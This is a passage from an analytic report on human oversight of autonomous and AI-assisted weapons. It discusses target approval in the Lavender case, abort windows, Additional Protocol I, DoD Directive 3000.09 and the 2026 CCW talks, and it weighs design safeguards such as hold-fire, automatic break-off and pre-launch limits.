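The same shortage of attention affects people who approve targets before any weapon is in the air. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Lemkin Institute's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026) repeats his report that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly, and that officers sometimes approved a target in as little as 20 seconds.

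If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. According to Abraham's sources, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because they expected a woman on the list to be an error. This check could not catch a militant's male relative or a man who shared a militant's name. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) note in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that officers reportedly often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

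The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

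Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, later reported by The Guardian, in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find people who resembled known militants. He too stressed that people made the decisions. The talk supports the claim that Israel had software of this kind, but it doesn't cover how long officers spent on each name in Gaza after October 2023. That figure comes from anonymous officers, and the rules the military cites don't show what a tired analyst did with dozens of names a day.

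Checking each name on a target list for only 20 seconds is a policy that commanders can change, because the names can wait until tomorrow. When a munition is diving at a truck, by contrast, the operator has to decide before it hits. Checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly five weeks for 50 people working six eight-hour shifts a week. An army can do this if it is willing to strike more slowly.

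### Approving a list and watching an attack

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) finds that autonomous weapons and software that helps people choose targets both change the part people play in targeting, but differ in their scope of use. That difference matters for overrides. Someone who approves a list of targets suggested by software uses phone records, photographs and reports that may be days old to judge whether a person or building is a lawful target, while the operator of a munition judges what is in front of the camera now.

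These checks catch different mistakes. Live video can show children entering a courtyard, but it can't show that a man there shares a name with a militant. An analyst reading the files might catch the mistaken identity but can't know who will be in the house when the bomb lands. Abraham's sources said that officers had sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody checked again before the strike. Approving the list hours earlier could not have prevented that, and live video might not have either if the target had been indoors.

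An army can therefore truthfully say that a person approved every target even if nobody watched the attack. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that he also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

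The promise doesn't establish how carefully they decide. Suppose an army approves 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve them all and be idle about three quarters of the time. At 20 minutes per target, the army would need at least 14 people working around the clock, which a large force could easily provide. Analysts may also have prepared many of the targets months earlier. Judging whether approval was careless requires comparing the number of strikes with the number of reviewers and the minutes they spent, because a fast campaign alone doesn't prove it.

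More time helps only if the reviewer has current information. The Lemkin Institute blames faster targeting with AI for the deaths of schoolgirls in Minab, Iran. But if a file wrongly describes a school as a military site, a reviewer could study the file for an hour and still approve the strike, when they might have stopped it within seconds of seeing a recent photograph of the playground.

### The hearing in Washington

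Witnesses raised similar concerns with members of Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They spoke to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that investigates human rights but can't pass laws. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

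The witnesses' warning is consistent with the queue calculation, but it is an argument about risk, not a measurement of how often reviewers miss errors. Some of the organisations had also already taken a position. Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch's briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Armies hold the records needed to test the claim: how long each reviewer spent, how many proposals they rejected, and how many approved targets turned out to be wrong.

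The commission's record includes Abraham's article on Lavender and The New York Times' report on the Russian drone without an antenna that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Requiring a person to approve each exact target would forbid a drone from selecting a propane tank at a petrol station by itself, but the officers using Lavender, who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, were already following such a rule.

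## What law and military policy require

The law of war requires an operator to stop some attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The attacker must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

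An operator who recognises the pipes on the truck must therefore abort the attack. If a bus stops beside a real rocket launcher, the operator has to weigh the passengers' lives against the value of destroying the launcher, possibly within seconds. The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention cameras or radio links.

### When nobody sees the mistake

Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel begins only when someone involved in the attack notices the mistake, so it never arises if nobody is watching the video. The law's treatment of ordinary weapons supports this reading. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and crews typically can't redirect a GPS-guided bomb, but the law doesn't forbid either weapon for that reason.

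On a broader reading, a commander can't avoid the duty by switching off the screen. Other parts of Article 57 require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons. An attacker who could easily have watched the truck but chose not to may have breached one of these duties even if nobody saw the pipes.

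The narrow reading fits the words of Article 57(2)(b) better, so the law probably contains no general duty to keep a working abort. But the duty to choose weapons with care may require an abort where one is available and would make civilians safer. If an army has two munitions with the same range and warhead, and only one has a video link and an abort, it would need a good reason to use the other on a road with civilian traffic.

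The comparison with artillery also gets weaker as flights get longer. A person chooses where to fire a shell, and it usually lands within a minute or two. A munition that searches for two hours may attack a vehicle that was not there at launch, so a check before launch can't replace a check during the attack.

A similar problem arises when the operator misses evidence on the screen. In Kabul, the video showed a child two minutes before the launch, but the strike cell didn't notice. If "apparent" means what the team saw, the duty to cancel did not arise from that video. If it means what a reasonably careful observer would have seen, whether the duty arose depends on how clear the picture was. The second meaning is better for civilians because it gives armies a reason to train operators against automation bias, but investigators would then be judging a hurried decision by video they can replay.

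Sometimes the operator sees the mistake but can't act because the link has failed. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and the ICRC's 2005 study of it describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. An operator whose abort command can't reach the munition has not breached that rule. It is harder to judge a commander who expected jamming and still approved a launch towards a busy road.

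The customary rule matters because the United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, and all three use or make weapons described earlier.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense sets out a detailed policy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version with the same title. The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

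The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated copy of the directive that the phrase did not change in 2023 and has been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it.

The directive permits autonomous weapons and sets out how officials may approve them, but it does not require a person to review each attack. Human judgment can therefore come earlier, when a commander decides where to send a weapon and what it may attack. This lets the military demand more supervision in a town than on the open sea. But a commander who activates a weapon for two hours and an operator who studies every target could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

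Some of the other requirements do help operators intervene. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for deactivating its functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But even with a clear procedure, the deactivation command may not arrive before a diving munition hits the truck.

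#### Weapons that an operator supervises

The directive has a category for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. Their designers must give operators the ability to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails.

This standard works differently for a weapon that fires repeatedly and a munition that attacks once. The Gettysburg fired two missiles at different jets, about a minute apart. If an automatic system had fired them, a supervisor who stopped it after the first launch would have limited the damage but not saved the first aircraft. A single loitering munition does all its damage when it hits, so the operator has to stop it before impact. The directive gives no figure for how much damage is unacceptable, and it doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be in the supervised category.

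Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Among other things, the officials must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Under the local defence exception, some supervised weapons do not need this senior review. They must be for use against materiel, such as missiles or vehicles, to defend bases, or vessels and vehicles with people aboard, from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The rest of the directive still applies, including its rules on testing and training.

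A Phalanx gun protecting a ship fits the exception, but a munition that searches for rocket launchers behind a front line does not. A ship has little time to respond, which is a good reason for the difference, but the best-documented fatal errors also come from air defence. The exception depends on the weapon's intended targets, so limiting it to materiel doesn't protect the pilot of a misclassified jet.

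The directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it lists laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples. It therefore doesn't regulate a shift cold, in which the crew uses a laser to steer a missile away.

#### Lost communications

If communications failed, the 2012 directive allowed a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent clause. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

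The distinction still matters because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. "That formation of tanks" counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" doesn't. The table shows how these definitions apply to a drone that loses its link on the way to a truck.

| What the designers intend the drone to do | Category under the 2023 directive |
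| --- | --- |
| Continue to the truck that the operator marked | Semi-autonomous |
| Search for another truck of the same type | Autonomous, so it generally needs senior review |
| Break off and wait for the operator | Semi-autonomous, if the operator selects every target |

If the lock slips to a bus by accident, the engagement is unintended, but the drone is still classed as semi-autonomous. A drone that stays on the marked truck can also remain semi-autonomous, even though nobody can abort the attack after the link fails. The operator's selection of the target meets that definition even if the operator mistook the pipes for rocket tubes.

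Another clause in the directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get more input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the commander made a working link one of those limits, the drone would have to end its attack if it lost the link. The directive leaves that choice to the commander and the designers.

### The Senate committee's provisions

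The 2023 directive was still in force in mid-2026, and no revision appears to have followed. In late July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed putting much of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law. The draft would also keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explain it in more detail. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene in or end an attack.

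The committee also wanted fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. These mechanisms would help if the targeting software failed while the radio link still worked. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't take control, and a fail-safe would have to make the weapon abort the attack by itself.

The proposal's record-keeping provisions may be the most useful ones for judging overrides. Weapons would have to keep data on how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An abort that saved a civilian truck could count as a near miss, so the repository might provide the record of successful and failed aborts that is missing today. The proposal would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two thirds.

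The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the proposal was not meant to slow their adoption. Both parties supported the text, which the Republican majority accepted and which largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. But the provisions had not become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still debating what to put in the annual defence bill, according to a Washington Sun report that month. The House and Senate have to agree on a single text, and they can drop provisions from one chamber's draft when they do.

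### The UN experts' text

Governments have discussed international rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted a report with elements for a possible future agreement.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari quotes and criticises the report's definition. The definition covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the whole can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

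The word "capable" matters for overrides. On the last day of talks, the chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A munition with both manual and autonomous modes would therefore seem to fall under the definition even when its crew uses the manual mode. This would avoid arguments like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya, at least about whether the rules apply. Much like the US directive, the chair also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon selects.

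Sari objects that "operating together" could cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can feed data into an attack. An army might therefore have to include the second drone, which gives the operator a side view of the truck, in the weapon's legal review. That could delay the fielding of some useful safety equipment, but it would also make reviewers examine the pictures an override depends on.

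#### Wording on human control

Paragraph 36 of the report contains the main provisions on human control. Some months earlier, the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. States should ensure that the weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner", have a mechanism that makes them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both.

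The words "and/or" weaken this recommendation considerably. Suppose a munition has no radio receiver but destroys itself after 30 minutes if it finds no target. Its self-destruct mechanism is enough to meet the draft's recommendation, but nobody can stop it from attacking the wrong truck in the fifth minute. The timer only protects people from an armed munition that keeps searching for too long.

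To address operators' mistakes, the draft also called for states to provide understandable interfaces and training, and to prevent or reduce automation bias "as much as possible". It did not specify how many errors an operator should be able to catch.

The group revised the draft before adopting its report. Greece said it preferred the original wording of paragraph 36 but could accept "control and human judgment", according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey stated for the record that it interprets references to control and judgment as creating no new legal standards and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

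States had disagreed for some time about when the law requires human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked them in June 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. If control beforehand is enough, a weapon with no abort function can comply. Both sides could accept the December draft because the phrase "context-appropriate" left the question open.

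#### The ICRC's position

In 2021, the ICRC called for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. It wants a binding treaty, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control in the draft report and to start negotiating in 2027. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked them to keep paragraph 36.

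The ICRC considers two further rules essential. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The short time available for an override supports this prohibition. In the dive example, the operator had about 12 seconds to judge a vehicle but only 2.5 to judge a person, and a soldier may raise their hands when even less time remains.

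The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time a weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change, so an operator would have less to correct at the last moment. The rule would still not protect civilians who come near the target, such as a cyclist who rides up beside a tank.

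### How much time an operator should have

The phrase "in a timely manner" could mean very different things. A rule could require that operators be able to intervene at any time, in sufficient time, or where feasible. The table applies each standard to three situations, using the figures from the dive example.

| Standard | Working link, munition diving at a person | Link lost after lock-on | Weapon with no way to receive commands |
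| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At any time | Fails in about the last two seconds | Fails | Fails |
| In sufficient time | Depends on whether 2.5 seconds is enough to judge | Fails for errors that appear after the link is lost | Fails |
| Where feasible | Met | Arguably met, because jamming made an abort impossible | Depends on whether the designers could have included a link |

Taken literally, "at any time" would prohibit almost every munition, because even the most agile one eventually gets too close to its target to turn away. States would probably read an exception into it, and they would then have to agree on how many seconds the exception covers.

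If the "where feasible" test applies only during an attack, a weapon can pass because its link has failed or because its designers never gave it one. The test is more demanding if it also applies when an army buys and chooses its weapons. An army that could have used a fibre-optic drone at short range would then have trouble arguing that jamming made an abort infeasible.

"In sufficient time" is the most useful of the three because it depends on what the operator has to do. It could still mean little unless states attach a measurement to it, such as the minimum time an operator must have left after subtracting video delay, command delay and the time the weapon takes to turn. Even a required minimum wouldn't ensure that the operator notices the error.

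### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had a large diplomatic majority going into the CCW's review conference. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

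That vote overstates the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be legally binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are most of its 128 parties, but the parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal.

Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that the experts negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the September report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

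The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

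The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and had earlier said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Turkey, which also opposes a binding instrument, insisted in September that the experts' report should not restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data.

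Most participating governments said that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

Russia is right that existing law covers the clearest case for an override, since an operator who sees that the target is civilian and can still abort the attack must do so. But the law is much less clear about whether an army may use a weapon that nobody can watch or stop, and a new rule could settle that.

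A binding rule would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could check whether a munition has a receiver, but they could not easily check whether its crew left the link on during an attack. An army that expects its enemy to cheat may not want to give up drones that keep working under jamming. These are reasons to include records and investigations in an agreement. The December 2025 draft called for effective internal investigations of incidents that may have broken the law.

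States that want a treaty could also avoid the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating one elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might set clear rules on human intervention but fail to bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

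## Safer defaults and limits set before launch

No treaty sets a minimum veto window, but designers and commanders can rely less on an operator's last-second reaction. They can change what the weapon does while it waits for the operator's decision, or set limits before launch on what it may attack.

The table lists five changes to a munition or its interface, and what each could do about errors from the earlier examples.

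| Change | Pipes mistaken for rocket tubes | Cyclist arrives during the dive | Link fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire until a person approves | Stopped if the operator sees the pipes | No help | No attack, unless approval came first |
| Circle near the target until a person confirms | Better chance, from a closer view | Less likely, because the dive is shorter | No attack, unless confirmation came first |
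| Refer low-confidence labels to the operator | Helps only if the score is low | No help | Holds fire on referred targets only |
| Break off automatically when the scene changes | No help | Can stop the attack | Still works |
| Show why the software chose the target | May help or mislead | No help | No help |

### Waiting for a person

If the weapon holds fire until a person approves, the army may lose the target, but the operator no longer has to veto the strike before a deadline. The operator still needs an image detailed enough to identify the target. From 1,500 metres, the camera in the dive example puts fewer than six pixels across a vehicle, too few to tell a truck from a tank reliably, however long the operator looks.

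At least one fast-moving defence already requires human approval before it fires. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases. The software tracks the incoming round and draws a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the airspace is clear, and presses a button to authorise the shot. The no-fire sector and the human check each protect friendly aircraft, though the check adds little protection if the operator presses the button out of habit.

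Circling closer to the target gives the operator a better picture. Suppose the munition circles 300 metres out from the truck and 225 metres up, with a camera that swivels to face it. The truck is then 375 metres away, close enough for a 90% chance of identifying a vehicle. At 45 metres per second, one lap takes 42 seconds and shows the truck from every side, including the end where the pipes stick out. Once the operator confirms, the munition takes just over 8 seconds to reach the target, compared with 33 seconds from 1,500 metres, so there is less time for a cyclist to ride up after that.

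But soldiers can hear a drone at that distance and shoot at it, and the driver of a real rocket launcher may use those 42 seconds to reach some trees. A munition with two minutes of battery left can fly fewer than three laps, and then it needs a safe place to come down. The Marines' test of the Hero 400EC showed that a munition can break off and try again, but not whether operators use a second look to catch errors.

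Operators could also use a command milder than an abort. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) classifies the ways people can intervene, such as pausing a system, taking over its controls or temporarily changing its thresholds. In one example, a driver pauses a self-parking car while preschoolers walk past. The car later resumes by itself, so the driver doesn't have to remember to switch the automation back on. A munition should instead keep holding fire when the pause ends. Otherwise the pause would only postpone the deadline for a veto, and the munition might attack while the operator was still studying the pipes.

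### Why a confidence threshold misses some errors

If the weapon refers only low-confidence targets to the operator and attacks the rest on its own, the operator has more time to check each referred target. But the weapon has to hold fire until the operator answers, because under a veto system it would attack the referred target unless the operator objected in time.

The weakness lies in what the confidence score measures. Many classifiers give a raw score to each category they were built to recognise and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

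confidence in category *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all categories)

Here *z* is the raw score. If a classifier has three categories, none of which is "truck carrying pipes", and gives the truck 9 for "rocket launcher", 2 for "tank" and 1 for "car", its confidence in "rocket launcher" is 99.9%. If all three raw scores were ten points lower, as might happen with an object unlike anything in the training images, the confidence would still be 99.9%, because it only compares the categories with one another.

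Scharre cites a study in which classifiers identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The researchers generated those images to fool the software, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens on a road. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran the Tomahawk experiment with Guerlain, gives more ordinary examples in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where a classifier struggles with a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions. A bus is much more likely to be on its side in a war than in traffic.

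The first classifier in the earlier example made 50 errors in 1,000 engagements. Suppose a threshold refers 200 engagements to the operator, including 30 of the errors. The weapon then makes the other 20 wrong attacks without review. An operator who checked all 1,000 engagements and caught 60% of the errors would also miss 20, so the threshold does as well as a full check only if the operator catches all 30 referred errors. Errors make up 15% of the referred engagements, compared with 5% of the full set, which should make them easier to catch, but the operator is still unlikely to catch all 30.

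Designers could also send the operator a random tenth of the high-confidence attacks for review. That would add 80 checks and expose about two of the 20 hidden errors. It would protect few people directly, but over time it would show how often the classifier's high-confidence classifications are wrong.

### Breaking off automatically

Software on the munition can monitor the ground around the target and break off the attack if something enters that area. This works without a link and avoids both latency and the operator's reaction time. If the software needs 0.2 seconds to react and the munition needs 1.65 seconds to turn, the munition can avoid a cyclist who arrives 1.85 seconds before impact. With a working short-range link, an operator would have no time to abort for a cyclist who arrived 2.25 seconds before impact.

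The software only has to detect that something has arrived, not identify it. By Johnson's measure, detection takes two pixels across an object. The camera in the dive example puts two pixels across a person at almost 1,400 metres, whereas identification is possible only at 215 metres. Johnson tested human observers, not software, but even a program that needed eight pixels could detect a person at about 340 metres, 7.6 seconds before impact.

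This cautious rule would lose many real targets. Smoke, a dog or an enemy soldier walking up to the launcher could make the munition break off its attack. An enemy who learned the rule could protect a launcher by driving cars past it or keeping civilians nearby. The rule also would not protect the truck with the pipes, because the truck was mislabeled from the start and nothing in the scene changes.

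The Harpy already breaks off when its target radar goes silent, and C-RAM avoids firing near friendly aircraft. Both rely on radio or radar signals, which are much easier to interpret than video of a street. A test for munitions with cameras would have to count both the arrivals the software misses and the correct attacks it abandons.

### Showing why the software chose a target

An interface can highlight the parts of the picture that led to the label. If it highlights the ends of the pipes, the operator looks in the right place and may see that they aren't rocket tubes. The highlight could equally make the label look well founded. Puscas reports evidence from research on automation that people performed better, and took over from a system better, when the display showed the system's uncertainty. But explanations can persuade people to trust a wrong answer, and in combat they can add to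 an operator's workload.

Puscas doubts that a percentage alone helps operators. If the screen shows an accurate 87% probability that a target is legitimate, 13 of every 100 such attacks would be on illegitimate targets, and the operator still cannot tell whether this is one of them.

Reading an explanation also uses up part of the veto window. In the dive example, two seconds of reading would leave more than 10 of the 12.4 seconds for judging a vehicle, but only half a second for judging a person. The explanation is therefore most useful while the munition is still circling.

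### Limits set before launch

None of these designs catches every error, so a commander also has to limit the harm from errors that nobody stops. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, recommends restricting the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects. The UN draft of December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS also covers the number of attacks, and would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention.

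A time limit lowers the chance that a munition will mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. Suppose 30 civilian trucks an hour pass through a munition's search area, and the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 for a rocket launcher. In a two-hour search, the munition encounters 60 trucks and has a 5.8% chance of making at least one such mistake. In ten minutes it encounters five, and the chance is 0.5%.

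Scharre similarly compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. Even with the same seeker and warhead, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target.

But a shorter search also finds fewer real launchers. If it reduces right and wrong attacks in the same proportion, the army still makes as many mistakes for each launcher it destroys, and it may launch twelve times as many munitions to compensate. A time limit reduces the mistakes per launcher destroyed mainly because the crew's knowledge of the area is fresher.

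Limits on target type and place can improve the ratio directly. A munition that may attack only tanks will seldom encounter a civilian vehicle that looks like its target. One restricted to a stretch of front that civilians have left will encounter few civilian vehicles of any kind. However, the army can't use the first against rocket launchers built on truck chassis, or the second on roads with civilian traffic.

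Commanders can also try to keep civilians out of the area. Boulanin and colleagues mention exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and barriers and warnings on land, but expect these to be difficult in towns. A munition can also be programmed to stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area. This safeguard depends on navigation, so jamming could let the munition leave the area without triggering it.

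Limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make reduces the harm from a repeated error. A drone with four missiles that mistakes pipes for rocket tubes could hit four trucks leaving the same builder's yard. If it had to stop after one attack until someone had checked the result, it would hit only one truck before the check.

Earlier autonomous weapons often had such limits built into their task, as with a gun that only defends the ship it is mounted on. ARI considers the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military settings a more urgent concern than autonomy itself. A commander who sends a munition over unfamiliar roads has to set limits that were built into the older weapon's task.

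Those limits depend on testing, because a commander can't judge the risk of a two-hour search without knowing how often the classifier errs. To show with 95% confidence that it misclassifies fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). Even then, the result would hold only for scenes like those in the test. Scharre describes how the computers on eight F-22 fighters failed when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testers had not discovered how crossing it would affect the software.

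### A person who stops the next mistake

Scharre's case for keeping a person involved holds even if operators are poor at spotting the first error. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake at once, whereas every copy of a classifier has the same fault. As a fail-safe, a person may not prevent a failure but can keep it from spreading. If a software update made 20 munitions mistake buses for troop carriers, an operator who had to approve each attack could stop the remaining attacks after the first bus was hit.

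How much this helps depends on how quickly someone discovers the mistake. If wrong attacks come every *τ* seconds and it takes *D* seconds to discover the first and stop the rest, roughly 1 + *D*/*τ* attacks go ahead. In the Gettysburg case, the order to hold or cease fire took almost five minutes. At one attack a minute, that delay would allow about six. If all 20 munitions dive together, nobody can limit the damage. A munition's camera is also destroyed on impact, so the operator may need a second drone to find out that the vehicle it hit was a bus.

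Scharre credits human involvement with preventing the Patriot errors of 2003 from becoming mass shootdowns of friendly aircraft. That is plausible, although a different fault led to the loss of the F/A-18 eleven days after the Tornado.

A person can sometimes stop the first mistake, as in an incident from NATO's air war over Kosovo that Scharre also recounts. On 17 April 1999, a US F-15E crew attacked what they believed was a mobile radar in Serbia with an AGM-130, a weapon that a crew member steers using an infrared picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

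This is very close to the override that makers promise, since the officer spared a wrong target after about nine seconds of judgement. As in a shift cold, though, the officer was already steering and had no software label to contradict. The reported figures are probably rough, because a weapon with three seconds left would have to accelerate sideways at almost 7 g to move 300 metres off its path.

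### Certifying the weapon

The following month, in the same air war, a US GPS-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards (460 metres) away. Faulty maps had contributed to the wrong coordinates, and reviewers did not catch the error before the attack. Cummings also cites a 1994 attack in which US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind that shootdown.

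Cummings concludes that people identify targets badly under time pressure, even when a camera sends them video until impact. Stress and bias still affect the operator, and even a fully attentive one takes about half a second to see a problem and act. People should therefore decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. The weapon should have to show in rigorous tests that it identifies targets and handles unexpected events significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. Cummings argues that armies would be obligated to use a weapon that met this standard.

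In 2019 Cummings thought computer vision was far from good enough for moving targets. It has improved a great deal since, but the proposed standard is still sensible. Heller (2023) supports comparing autonomous weapons with real people, objecting that critics assume an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

The embassy bombing also shows the risk of relying on decisions made before launch. Planners usually have days or weeks to study a fixed target, but here they still chose the wrong building. Live video saved the church because a steeple is easy to recognise, but the embassy had no such obvious feature to alert a crew looking for a warehouse, so video might not have saved it.

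The Black Hawk case is limited evidence about overrides, because those pilots were choosing to attack. An operator who can only stop attacks may waste a munition or lose a target, but can't add to the software's wrong attacks. An army could therefore certify a weapon as Cummings proposes and still keep the abort button. Air defence is an exception, since wrongly stopping an interception may let a missile through.

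### Judging a particular attack

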